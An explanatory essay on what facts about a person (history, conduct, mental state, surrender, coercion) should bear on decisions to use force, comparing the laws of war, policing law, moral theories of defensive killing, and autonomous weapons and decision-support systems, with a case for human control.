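# Facts about a person in decisions to use force: what humans weigh, what automated systems miss, and the case for human control

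## The facts about a person that bear on a decision to use force

Soldiers decide whether to kill someone, police officers whether to shoot or arrest someone, and judges whether to jail someone before trial. Each decision to use force depends partly on facts about the person: what they are doing, what they have done before, what they intend, and whether they are ill or surrendering. The term *contextual information* covers facts about a person and their situation that change what an observed act means, or whether anyone may justly use force against them. Armies, police forces and courts now use sensors and software for parts of this work, and a common objection is that machines miss context.

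### A man with a rifle

Four soldiers hold a checkpoint on a country road during an armed conflict. A man with a rifle comes round the bend 200 metres away and walks towards them. They know nothing else about him. He has not aimed at anyone, and they have cover and a little time, so they should hold their fire, shout at him to stop and watch what he does. Many rules of engagement (the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire) require hostile intent, meaning an apparent intention to attack, and carrying a rifle along a road is only weak evidence of that. If he belongs to the enemy's army, the laws of war may let them shoot without any sign of an attack, but they cannot yet tell whether he does.

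Now change one fact at a time, and leave the rifle and the walk as they are.

A shepherd who carries a rifle to protect against wolves has to pass a checkpoint to reach his pasture. He is not going to attack, so the soldiers should have him unload the rifle and let him through.

If he has killed before, that does not show that he is attacking now, but it may still matter, and much depends on whom he killed and when. If he shot two soldiers at another checkpoint last month, after walking up in just this way, these four have good reason to order him to drop the rifle while he is still far off, and to read a sudden movement less charitably. If he killed a neighbour in a quarrel twenty years ago, they can infer rather little from that about what he will do this afternoon.

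Suppose soldiers shout at a man with a rifle to stop, but he is psychotic and the orders make no sense to him. His failure to stop is then poor evidence that he means harm. Shouting louder will not help, though distance and a calm voice might. But if he aims the rifle at the soldiers, they face the same danger as from anyone else.

A person may be forced to attack. Suppose gunmen hold a man's children and have told him to walk up to soldiers and open fire. He really is going to attack, but he is hardly to blame for it. Soldiers who knew this would look harder for a way to stop him alive, though they might still have to shoot.

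A man trying to surrender may be an enemy fighter who killed one of the soldiers' friends that morning, but that does not permit them to shoot him. A person who clearly shows that he is giving up, and who attempts nothing hostile, is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and the soldiers should take him prisoner.

These facts affect the decision in different ways. The earlier killing changes the odds of an attack, and the man's trade changes how the rifle should be interpreted. Illness and coercion may not change the danger at all, but they affect how far he is to blame and what might stop him. Philosophers disagree about how much the blame should count. Surrender removes the permission to shoot, however likely an attack seemed a minute earlier. A camera on the checkpoint roof might record nearly the same film in all of these cases except surrender, and even then the difference could be as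 small as a rifle held by the barrel.

### Four kinds of fact

| Kind of fact | At the checkpoint | How the soldiers could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | Convictions, an earlier attack, contacts with an armed group | Someone identifies him and looks him up |
| Visible conduct | The rifle, his pace, his hands, his response to an order | They watch him |
| Inferred mental state | Whether he means to fire; whether he is psychotic | They infer it from his conduct, his speech and whatever else they know |
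| Surrounding situation | A flock behind him, gunmen on the ridge, fighting nearby | They look beyond him, and draw on local knowledge |

These categories are rough. A psychiatric diagnosis from six years ago belongs to recorded history, but whether the man is psychotic this afternoon is a fact about his mental state. Coercion belongs to the situation, because the gunmen exist whether or not he thinks about them, but it also explains what he intends.

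Recorded history is the kind of fact that a machine can most plausibly handle better than a person. A database can hold every conviction and reported attack in a province, with dates, and return an entry in a second, and no officer can remember that much. But the record holds only what somebody entered, may list an arrest that never led to a conviction, and is worse than useless if the system has matched the wrong man. Even so, the claim that automated systems miss context needs qualifying, because past violence is also context and a file may preserve it better than the officer at a checkpoint.

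A human or a machine has to infer a person's intention or illness on the spot, from signs that fit several explanations. No file contains what the person intends at that moment, though a record may make one guess more likely than another.

"Mental state" can mean what a person intends or believes, for example that he means to fire or that he thinks the soldiers are bandits. It can also mean a condition that affects his control over what he does, such as illness, disability or intoxication. One cannot be inferred from the other, since a psychotic man may have a definite intention to kill and a sober, healthy man with a rifle may only intend to get home. Intention mainly helps show whether a person is about to attack, while his condition bears more on what might stop him and how far he is responsible.

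A person's condition can also make the evidence about his intentions unreliable. If a man keeps walking after soldiers shout "stop", this suggests defiance only if he can hear, understand and comply with the order. A deaf man can't hear it, and a drunk or psychotic man may be unable to understand it or comply.

### From identification to attack

The soldiers at the checkpoint have seconds or minutes to decide, but a planned attack takes much longer and involves many people. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO plans one, drawing on NATO doctrine, Ekelhof's observation of exercises and courses, and interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

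The process has six phases. The commander first turns political guidance into military objectives. Most of the choosing happens in the second phase, when staff develop targets. They vet each target by checking that the intelligence behind it is correct, and they validate it by asking, among other things, whether an attack would serve the objectives and comply with the laws of war, and what would follow from leaving the target alone. In the third phase they match a weapon to the target and estimate the incidental damage. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the target to a unit. The unit plans the mission and carries it out in a sequence that soldiers summarize as "find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess". Finally, staff assess the attack's effects and lawfulness, and their findings feed back into the objectives. In practice the phases overlap, and work can return to earlier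 phases.

Suppose the man with the rifle is on such a target list. Analysts probably put him there because of his recorded history, such as attacks, contacts or a role in an armed group. Several staffs have reviewed the entry. A board that typically includes a legal adviser has discussed it, and the commander could have suspended it for lack of intelligence. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so most of the work is done before any weapon is in the air. However, someone must still establish at the end two facts that the file cannot supply: whether the man on the screen is the man on the list, and whether he has just thrown his rifle away.

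Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of this account because soldiers defending themselves have less time to plan and don't go through an elaborate targeting process. The checkpoint belongs with self-defence, and a police encounter mostly does too. An officer who answers a call about a man with a gun may have only two sentences from a dispatcher and an address. She has no name to look up, and no board has discussed him. But she is close enough to speak to the man and see whether he understands her, and to hear his sister shout from the porch that he is ill. A targeting staff may have a thick file on a person but no contact with him. The officer also usually has a different aim, which is to end the danger and make an arrest if she can.

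The contrast has exceptions. Police who plan an arrest may have days to study a suspect, and soldiers often meet targets that nobody planned for.

### Where the human decision falls

Automation enters these decisions in several forms, and for each it is useful to ask when a human decides about this particular man.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With such a weapon, nobody has to decide about this man. Somebody chose a type of target earlier, and the weapon's sensors and software match him to it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes this as a generalized human decision, made in advance, which the weapon applies to a particular target during the attack. The user who activates the weapon does not know which target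 it will strike, or when and where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the core of the problem.

A gun turret at a checkpoint might be set to fire at anyone who carries a rifle within 100 metres. The officer who activates it at dawn makes a decision about people with rifles in general. If a shepherd carrying a rifle arrives at noon, the turret will fire at him unless its settings already account for whatever distinguishes him from an attacker, or a supervisor notices it in time.

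Boulanin and colleagues list three types of control over such a weapon. Its users can restrict what it attacks, for how long and over what area; they can keep civilians away from where it operates; and they can supervise it and intervene. If the turret fires only at incoming missiles, or if a fence keeps everyone off the road, the question about the shepherd is much less likely to arise. If it does arise, only supervision lets a person look at him.

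The definition depends on what the weapon does. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines. By contrast, a remotely operated drone can leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its operator (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

After more than a decade of talks, governments agreed on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) on 4 September 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS adopted it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The wording covers a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, who quotes it in *Characterizing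 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), argues that the wording, read literally, could cover a sensor or an analytical program merely because that component can contribute to an attack. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), explicitly stated that a system still falls within the characterization when a human operator sets the target parameters. On that reading, the turret qualifies even if the officer chose its settings carefully.

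A *decision-support system* is software that identifies, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. At the checkpoint, a tablet might match the man's face to a file and display a warning, and a soldier would then choose whether to shoot. Blanchard and Bruun find that such systems can be used throughout the targeting process, whereas autonomous weapons act only when the mission is carried out. Armies reportedly already use decision-support systems to nominate targets, for instance by flagging a person whose daily movements resemble those of other suspects. A false identification does harm only if a human acts on it, so the safeguard is a person able and willing to reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, weakens that safeguard.

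A *risk score* is a number that software or a clerk computes from recorded facts to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a new offence. It is a narrow kind of decision support, treated separately here because it draws on recorded history and leaves other facts for someone else to weigh. A judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant reads the score, hears the lawyers, and typically has more time than a soldier does. If the man on the road had a score of nine out of ten, the soldiers would learn that people with records like his often offend again, but not whether he has come to surrender.

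The same weapon system can change category when its operating mode changes. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to engage to an operator in manual mode but takes it over in "auto-fire" mode. It can be hard to tell from outside which mode was in use, and A News notes that public information does not always show how far humans took part in a given attack.

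The text that diplomats agreed on in September affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The text is not binding, and the United States sought flexibility in the passages on human judgment, according to Reuters's *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November the parties to the convention gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief as saying that such a treaty remains possible.

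Requiring human judgment does not settle what the human has to know about the man with the rifle. That depends on three further questions. The first is which facts about a person ought to count, and which ones people weigh in practice. The second is whether a human or a machine detects each fact, and how reliably. The third is whether human control makes the decision more likely to be based on those facts. Human control here means arrangements under which a person with adequate information, time and authority determines whether to use force. The presence of a human does not by itself answer the third question, because a soldier with four seconds to decide and a red box on a screen may have less information than the database holds.

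## What the laws of war and of policing count as relevant

The soldiers at the checkpoint and the officer who answers a call about an armed man work under different laws. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs fighting in an armed conflict. It lets soldiers attack some people simply because those people belong to a category, such as the enemy's army. Human rights law and national law govern policing, and they require an officer to have a reason to use force against a particular person at that moment. In *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm (2017) describes this as the difference between categorical targeting and a duty to individuate force.

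Soldiers in a war zone act under the standards of policing, not the law of war, when they put down a riot or exchange fire with bank robbers. Brehm adds that human rights law still applies during an armed conflict wherever the law of war does not displace it.

### Soldiers and civilians

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty mainly about wars between states, defines a civilian as anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, in which inhabitants spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the treaty does not define direct participation.

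From 2003 to 2008, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to have this law understood and applied, met with groups of 40 to 50 legal experts to try to clarify what counts as direct participation in hostilities. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the ICRC's conclusions. They do not bind states, and the experts disagreed about several of them.

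A regular soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the armed forces, whatever his job and whatever he is doing, unless he is medical or religious staff or is *hors de combat*. An army cook asleep in barracks is therefore a lawful target until he leaves active duty and returns to civilian life. If the man with the rifle is an enemy soldier, his intentions, past and motives have almost no legal relevance, though the rules of engagement for the soldiers facing him may be stricter.

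Under the laws of war, a shepherd is a civilian, and so is a man who shot two soldiers last month, if he acted alone. Soldiers may attack either of them only while he takes a direct part in hostilities.

### What counts as direct participation

Melzer requires an act to meet three conditions together: a threshold of harm, direct causation and a belligerent nexus.

To meet the *threshold of harm*, an act need only be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity. Wiretapping the enemy's high command or clearing its mines would be enough. An act that is unlikely to do military harm meets the threshold only if it is likely to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from attack. Refusing to act as an informant does not meet it, and neither does cutting off a town's electricity if this has no military effect. The experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked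 into a building where troops were sheltering, to tell the attackers where they were. She could take part without a weapon, and whether she did depended on how important her information was to the attack.

*Direct causation* means that the act brings about the harm in a single step, or forms an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Planting a roadside bomb meets this condition but assembling it in a workshop generally does not, although the experts could not agree about bomb-makers who work for armed groups. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly participates directly, whereas one who drives it from the factory to a port does not. The condition also covers people who never fire anything, such as a drone crew member who illuminates the target.

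An act has a *belligerent nexus* if it is specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Acts without this nexus include bank robbers shooting at police, refugees blocking a road that an army needs, and civilians using necessary force against soldiers who have come to loot, rape or murder.

Walking along a road with a rifle does not meet these conditions. Travelling to the place of a specific attack, however, counts as part of that attack. So the man keeps his protection if he is going to his sheep, but if he is on his way to shoot the soldiers, he has lost it before he raises the rifle.

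Melzer ties the belligerent nexus to the objective purpose of the act or operation, not to what the person intends. He says that personal distress and the mental ability to take responsibility for one's conduct generally make no difference. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably establish a civilian's motives during an operation. So if the gunmen who hold a man's children are fighting for one side in the war, he may lose his protection from attack when he goes to shoot soldiers for them. A child too young for lawful recruitment may lose it too. Melzer makes an exception for people who are not really acting, such as a driver who doesn't know that his truck contains a remote-controlled bomb, or a person whom fighters physically force to stand in front of them.

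By the same reasoning, a psychotic man who joins an attack would lose his protection even though he is ill. His illness can still matter as evidence. Melzer writes that the decisive question in practice is whether soldiers can reasonably perceive the conduct, in its circumstances, as designed to help one side by harming the other. It is harder for soldiers to conclude this about a man who is shouting at people who are not there.

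The experts thought it unhelpful, and possibly dangerous, to define direct participation in hostilities by hostile intent. Hostile intent is a concept from the rules of engagement, which each state writes for its own forces. These rules may forbid soldiers to fire on someone who is directly participating, and may allow them to defend themselves against violence unrelated to the war.

### When past violence counts

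A civilian who attacks soldiers is a lawful target while he prepares that specific attack, travels to it, carries it out and withdraws. He regains his protection once he has separated himself from the operation, for example by hiding his rifle and going back to his farm. A man who shot two soldiers at a checkpoint last month is not a lawful target while he eats dinner at home. Soldiers or police may arrest him, a court may try him, and anyone he threatens may defend themselves. If he walks up to the checkpoint again, the earlier attack is evidence of why he is approaching, but not a separate ground for shooting him.

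Lawyers call this the "revolving door" of civilian protection, and it frustrates armies. Melzer considers it an integral part of the law. He argues that a civilian who has gone home is not a military threat at that moment, and that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what he will do next, because civilians act under changing circumstances and sometimes under pressure. He also argues that civilians lose protection because of military necessity and not as a punishment, so a past killing does not by itself remove a civilian's protection.

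Melzer also argues that soldiers in the field could never reliably establish which civilians had attacked repeatedly and meant to continue. Better records would weaken this argument, which rests partly on the information armies had in 2009, but they would not affect the point about punishment. Even a complete list of a man's attacks does not show whether he is planning another.

### The dispute over continuous combat function

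Past violence matters more if the man belongs to an armed group. Insurgents rarely have enlistment papers and often wear no uniform, so armies need another way to identify members. Melzer uses the test of *continuous combat function*, under which a person belongs to the group's fighting force if his lasting role in it involves direct participation in hostilities. As long as he keeps that role he is not a civilian, and soldiers may attack him even while he sleeps. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can qualify before his first attack. Financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight, however much the group depends on them.

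A person's uniform, weapons or conduct may show that he has a fighting role in a group. Melzer's example of such conduct is repeatedly taking part in hostilities for a group in circumstances that indicate a continuing role. A record of past attacks can therefore help to make someone a lawful target, provided it shows that he has a fighting role now. A man who has left the group for good and returned to civilian life has regained his protection, even if he took part in many attacks.

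The main argument for this approach is parity. If insurgents became civilians again after every raid, they could attack government soldiers at any hour but be safe from attack between operations. Melzer fears that this would encourage fighters to pose as farmers by day, and that the disadvantaged army would lose confidence in the law and start to stretch or ignore it.

Israel's High Court of Justice reached a similar result by different reasoning in 2006. It classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that someone who has made a terrorist organization his "home" and carries out a chain of attacks with short rests between them loses his immunity for the whole chain, because each rest is preparation for the next attack. Melzer objects that this reasoning confuses two grounds for losing protection, what a person does and what role he holds, and that it relies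 on a continued intention which soldiers cannot verify. The objection has force, but the practical difference is smaller than it seems, because intelligence staff would collect much the same evidence under either approach. Both require connecting the man's past attacks to a role in an organization.

Parity also fails in the other direction. An army's cook is a lawful target because he is a soldier, while a cook who accompanies an armed group is a civilian because he does not fight. Some of the experts also disagreed with the ICRC about recruiters and trainers. No definition settles how much evidence an attacker needs, and the disarmament group Article 36 noted in 2019 that lawyers were still debating this as well as the criteria for a person's status.

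### Surrender, and killing where capture is possible

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is *hors de combat* from attack. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, have been left defenceless by wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule applies to enemy soldiers and insurgents alike, regardless of what is in their files.

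An enemy who is merely vulnerable is in a different position. Suppose soldiers have surrounded a house and can see an enemy fighter inside, alone and unarmed. He does not know they are there, so he has not surrendered. May they shoot him, or must they try to capture him?

The question of whether soldiers must capture a lawful target when possible, rather than kill, divided the ICRC's experts more sharply than most. One group held that soldiers may use lethal force only where capture is not possible. Another insisted that the law of war contains no such duty. Melzer took a middle position, that soldiers should use no more force than is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances, but do not have to attempt capture in every case. Critics of a duty to capture can point out that the specific treaty rules do not regulate how much force soldiers may use against a lawful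 target. Its supporters can reply that military necessity and humanity underlie all those rules, and that a person's lack of protection from attack does not permit soldiers to kill for no purpose.

Neither group claimed that soldiers must accept extra risk to save an enemy's life, or that they may kill him where there is manifestly no military need. They therefore disagreed only about a fairly narrow set of cases, in which capture would be safe but killing would still bring some advantage. If there is a duty to capture in these cases, it matters legally that the fighter is alone, unarmed and cut off; otherwise, those facts may affect only tactics. A drone crew with no troops nearby could rarely make a capture, so the duty would constrain them less than it would constrain the soldiers outside the house.

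### Doubt and the duty to check

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that the person is one. Melzer applies the same presumption when there is doubt about whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities or whether someone belongs to an armed group.

An attacker must be as certain as he reasonably can be in the circumstances, given the intelligence he has, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to either side. He does not need the certainty that a criminal court requires. Soldiers with seconds to decide may act on weaker evidence than planners with weeks. According to the experts, troops who respond to an attack usually know little about the people in front of them and have to rely on conduct, so they can generally use force only while the hostile act lasts. In a planned attack, an army with solid intelligence about a man's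 role in an armed group can rely on that record and strike when he is doing nothing hostile.

Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that delay, expense and risk to one's own troops can therefore affect how much checking the law requires. He argues that the duty covers two separate questions: whether this kind of person is a lawful target, and whether the person in view is one of them. Carelessness about the second question can kill civilians even when the attacker has answered the first carefully. During the Kosovo war, attackers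 hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they had mistaken it for a different building, not because they had misjudged the legal status of embassies.

Ignorance does not always excuse a commander. A committee reviewed NATO's bombing in the Kosovo war for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In a passage that Wolf quotes, it wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence about potential targets and must direct his forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly.

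In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target legally and identifying the individual. Sari argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual person the weapon will strike, so it continues until someone or something has identified that person. On this view, the officer who switches on the turret at dawn could not complete verification then, because the shepherd has not yet arrived. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests instead that operators must finish verifying before they launch an autonomous weapon. Whether a human must carry out every part of verification is a separate question.

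### Necessity and proportionality in policing

A police officer may not shoot someone merely because of the group they belong to. Under human rights law, police force must be *necessary*, meaning that nothing less harmful would achieve a lawful aim, and *proportionate*, meaning that the harm must not be excessive for the danger. The European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only where it is absolutely necessary for one of a few purposes, including defending someone from unlawful violence and making a lawful arrest.

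Each of these requirements depends on facts about the individual. In war, soldiers may kill the army cook in his sleep, but a police officer who finds a wanted murderer asleep has to arrest him. It also matters whether a suspect understands orders, whether he is close enough to hurt anyone, and whether the officer can safely wait. If a psychotic man would put down his rifle when officers keep their distance and speak calmly, shooting him is not necessary, though it may become so if he is about to fire.

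In the United States, the Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the Supreme Court held that police force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Courts consider all the circumstances, which can include the severity of the suspected crime and any warning the officer gave. The person's own conduct is always relevant because it indicates what threat he poses.

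Some courts had limited this inquiry to the moments just before an officer used force. In April 2016, an officer named Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid road tolls. Felix told him to get out, but Barnes restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot about two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts believed they could consider only those two seconds. They reasoned that an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, so the shooting was lawful.

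In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule. They held that the final moment will often matter most, but that the inquiry has no time limit, because earlier events can make ambiguous conduct look threatening or innocuous. They cited an earlier case in which police shot a driver whose car had almost come to a standstill. The shooting might have looked unjustified from the last instant alone, but the driver had just led police on a chase of more than five minutes, at times above 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away. Although context favoured the police in that case, it could favour Barnes's family in this one. Nahmod, who writes a treatise on civil-rights litigation, notes that most federal appeals courts already considered all the circumstances, so the decision mainly changed the law in the minority that did not.

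The Supreme Court did not decide whether Felix had acted lawfully. It sent the case back and left open whether a court should hold an officer's role in creating the danger against him, for instance if he jumped onto a moving car.

### What the officer knew

The American test covers only the facts known to the officer at the time. Under *Barnes*, those facts include past circumstances, so a conviction for shooting at police can count if the dispatcher tells the officer about it on the way to the scene, but it cannot justify the shooting if a detective finds it the next morning. The same limit can work against the person who was shot, because a psychiatric diagnosis that nobody had mentioned to the officer does not make the decision unreasonable in hindsight.

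A court judges an officer's use of force by the facts the officer had, because it is reviewing a choice and other facts could not have guided that choice. A court that used hindsight would condemn some officers for bad luck and excuse others who had shot recklessly at a man who later turned out to be dangerous. Taken alone, though, this limit gives an officer little legal incentive to find out more, whereas article 57 requires a military planner to seek information. The standard of a reasonable officer reduces this problem somewhat, because a reasonable officer would not ignore what is in front of her.

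Courts applying the American test can consider illness as they do other context. If the sister on the porch has shouted that her brother is ill and cannot follow orders, the officer has an innocent explanation for the brother's failure to drop the rifle. Under the reasoning in *Barnes*, a court should consider that explanation.

Software makes it harder to say what an officer knows. An officer who reads a warning on her screen knows what it says, even if the warning is wrong. The court in *Barnes* did not have to decide whether she also "knows" about a record that the system holds but never showed her.

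| Kind of fact | Law of war | Law of policing |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of an armed force or group | Often decisive: soldiers may attack a regular soldier, or a group member with a continuous combat function, at any time | Not a ground for lethal force; may help an officer judge the danger |
| Recorded history of violence | Does not make a civilian targetable once participation has ended; can be evidence of a fighting role or of what he is doing now | Can affect how an officer reads ambiguous conduct; in the American test, only if she knew of it |
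| Visible conduct | Decisive for civilians, who lose protection only during specific hostile acts | Central, because it indicates the threat |
| Surrender or incapacity | Ends permission to attack, unless the person then commits a hostile act or tries to escape | Usually removes the need for lethal force |
| Intention | The objective purpose of the act counts more than private motive; rules of engagement may add a test of hostile intent | Matters as evidence of what the person is about to do |
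| Illness or coercion | Generally does not preserve a participating civilian's protection; can affect how soldiers interpret the act | Can explain disobedience and make a less harmful response possible; does not rule out force against an immediate threat |
| Surrounding situation | Helps to show whether an act supports one side, and how much checking is feasible | Affects the danger to others and the alternatives to shooting |

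## What moral theories of defensive killing count as relevant

Under the laws of war, soldiers may shoot an enemy cook in his sleep, and whether an attacker is ill or coerced mostly doesn't matter. Many philosophers think the morality of killing depends more on facts about the individual. They ask whether killing this particular person would wrong him, but they disagree about which facts settle that.

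McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls a person *liable* if he has acted in such a way that killing him would neither wrong him nor violate his rights. Killing someone who is not liable needs a different justification, usually that it is the lesser evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates this with an engineer who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one workman. The workman keeps his right to life, so the engineer must prevent much more harm than he causes. Someone who kills a lone attacker to save only herself trades one life for one, so the killing is generally justified only if the attacker is liable.

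Suppose that a man at the checkpoint has raised his rifle and will kill one of the soldiers unless she shoots him first. She has done nothing to lose her own right to life. Consider three versions of him:

- He is a robber who wants her weapons and is happy to kill for them.
- He is psychotic and believes that the soldiers are demons who have come for his daughter.
- He is a conscript in an invading army, and his officer will shoot him if he does not attack.

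### Thomson: fault is irrelevant

Thomson's argument in *Self-Defense* (1991) would allow the soldier to shoot all three. Suppose a man who hates you is chasing you around a meadow in a truck, and you can stop him only by blowing it up with an anti-tank gun. Thomson thinks you may do so, and that you still may if the driver is instead blameless because a villain injected him with a drug that made him temporarily crazy. She even thinks that if a villain pushes a man off a cliff and he is about to crush you, you may deflect him to his death, although he is only falling.

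She argues that you have a right that the driver not kill you. He has no right to kill you, even if he is drugged, so he will violate your right if he does. You can prevent this only by killing him, so she concludes that he lacks a right that you not kill him, whether or not he is at fault.

Thomson denies that you may kill someone merely because he will otherwise kill you. If that were enough, the hateful driver could shoot you in self-defence as soon as you aimed at the truck. He may not, because when he drove at you, he lost his right not to be killed by you. The robber at the checkpoint likewise gains no right to fire when the soldier raises her weapon.

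Thomson allows that fault may matter when less is at stake: perhaps you may kill a villain to save your left foot, but may not kill a blameless man to save it. She also leaves open what to do when an attack is only probable, and sets war aside as too hard. Her argument therefore needs extending before it can guide soldiers at a checkpoint.

In *Self-Defense and the Psychotic Aggressor*, Fletcher and Chiesa (2009) reach a similar position in criminal law, that an aggressor in a street confrontation loses protections he would have at trial, including the right to plead insanity or duress.

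The main objection to Thomson's view is that only a responsible agent can violate a right. A falling boulder or a charging tiger can kill you, but morality does not constrain either, and McMahan argues that the falling man is in the same position. Thomson's defenders can reply that people sometimes fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a promised lunch. A sceptic might say that this helps only a little, because most people who forget a lunch could have written it down, whereas a man cannot prevent a psychosis by planning ahead.

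### McMahan: responsibility without blame

On McMahan's account, a person is liable to be killed if he is morally responsible, through action without objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm, even if he is not to blame for it. McMahan's example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in freak circumstances and will kill a pedestrian unless she destroys it. The driver chose to drive and knew that driving carries a tiny risk to others, so McMahan thinks it fair that he should bear the harm. By contrast, a man about to make a phone call is not liable if a villain has secretly wired his phone to a bomb, because he had no reason to suspect it. Critics object that this makes a life depend on a small difference in what each man could have foreseen.

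The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Otsuka's conditions for responsibility: a sound mind, control over one's actions and awareness that they are dangerous. The robber meets all three, but the psychotic man does not, so he keeps his right to life even while aiming at someone.

The conscript seems to meet them too, since he knows what he is doing and prefers it to dying. In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) describes a villain who puts a gun to a man's head and orders him to kill an unconscious stranger. If the man obeys, he may not be blameworthy, but he acts wrongly. By the same reasoning, the conscript is responsible for his attack, and the soldier may shoot him. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) classes both people who knowingly do wrong under duress and some people with cognitive impairments as "minimally responsible". So a man with a milder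 illness may be closer to the conscript than to the man who sees demons.

McMahan holds that liability comes in degrees, so the less responsible a person is, the less others may do to him. If the pedestrian could survive by accepting a minor injury and injuring the driver, she might have to do that instead of killing him. Likewise, if the soldier could save herself by diving into a ditch and breaking her wrist, she might owe that to the conscript but not to the robber. Shannon Brandt Ford argues that a defender must share the harm or risk equally with a non-culpable attacker if this lets both survive, and that she owes him less as his culpability increases. Blustein's *Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor* also defends a proportionality rule that distinguishes sane attackers from psychotic ones. Illness and duress can therefore affect how long the soldier should wait, even if they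 do not settle whether she may eventually shoot.

### Otsuka: the innocent attacker as a bystander

In 1994 Michael Otsuka and McMahan independently argued that it is normally wrong to kill an attacker who is not responsible for the threat he poses. McMahan then extended this claim to every innocent attacker, which would have included a conscript fully excused by duress, but he has since withdrawn the extension.

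Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, restates his original argument in three steps. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill you unless you stop it with a grenade, which would also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. Otsuka thinks you may not throw the grenade. In the second, she is inside the trolley, and he thinks you still may not throw it because her location should make no moral difference. In the third, there is no trolley, and her falling body is the threat. Otsuka argues that if killing her was wrong in the earlier cases, it is wrong in this one too. He extends the conclusion to attackers who are drugged or under mind control, which Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* calls surprising and counterintuitive.

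This view sometimes permits killing a blameless attacker. Otsuka imagines a foreign dignitary who sees a hologram of a pistol projected onto your hand and draws a gun to defend herself. Her mistake is reasonable, but she is of sound mind and knows what she is doing, so you may kill her to save yourself.

Some philosophers doubt the first step, because the grenade kills the bystander only as a side effect. Otsuka therefore uses a case of Thomson's, in which you can escape a subway train only by forcing your way into an alcove and crushing the person already there. Almost everyone would say you may not. Helen Frowe objects to such comparisons, arguing that a person who is going to kill you has a stronger duty to make sacrifices to prevent it than a person who is merely in your way. McMahan replies that no one can have a duty to avoid something that happens entirely outside her agency.

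McMahan admits he shares the intuition that one may kill a nonresponsible attacker. He thinks it comes from confusing excuse with permission, and from habits formed in judging ordinary attackers, who are usually culpable. He may be right, but an opponent could equally say that we extend our feelings about people in alcoves too far. The dispute rests heavily on intuitions about strange cases, and neither side has a decisive argument.

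The table applies each account to the soldier who can save only herself and must kill to do so. It includes the stricter *culpability* account, under which only blameworthy attackers are liable.

| Account | Robber | Psychotic man | Conscript under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | She may shoot | She may shoot | She may shoot |
| Culpability account | She may shoot | He is not liable | He is not liable if duress fully excuses him |
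| McMahan | She may shoot | She may not, if he is not responsible at all | She may shoot, but may have to accept some harm first if that would avoid it |
| Otsuka | She may shoot | She may not | She may shoot, if he is of sound mind, in control and aware of the danger |

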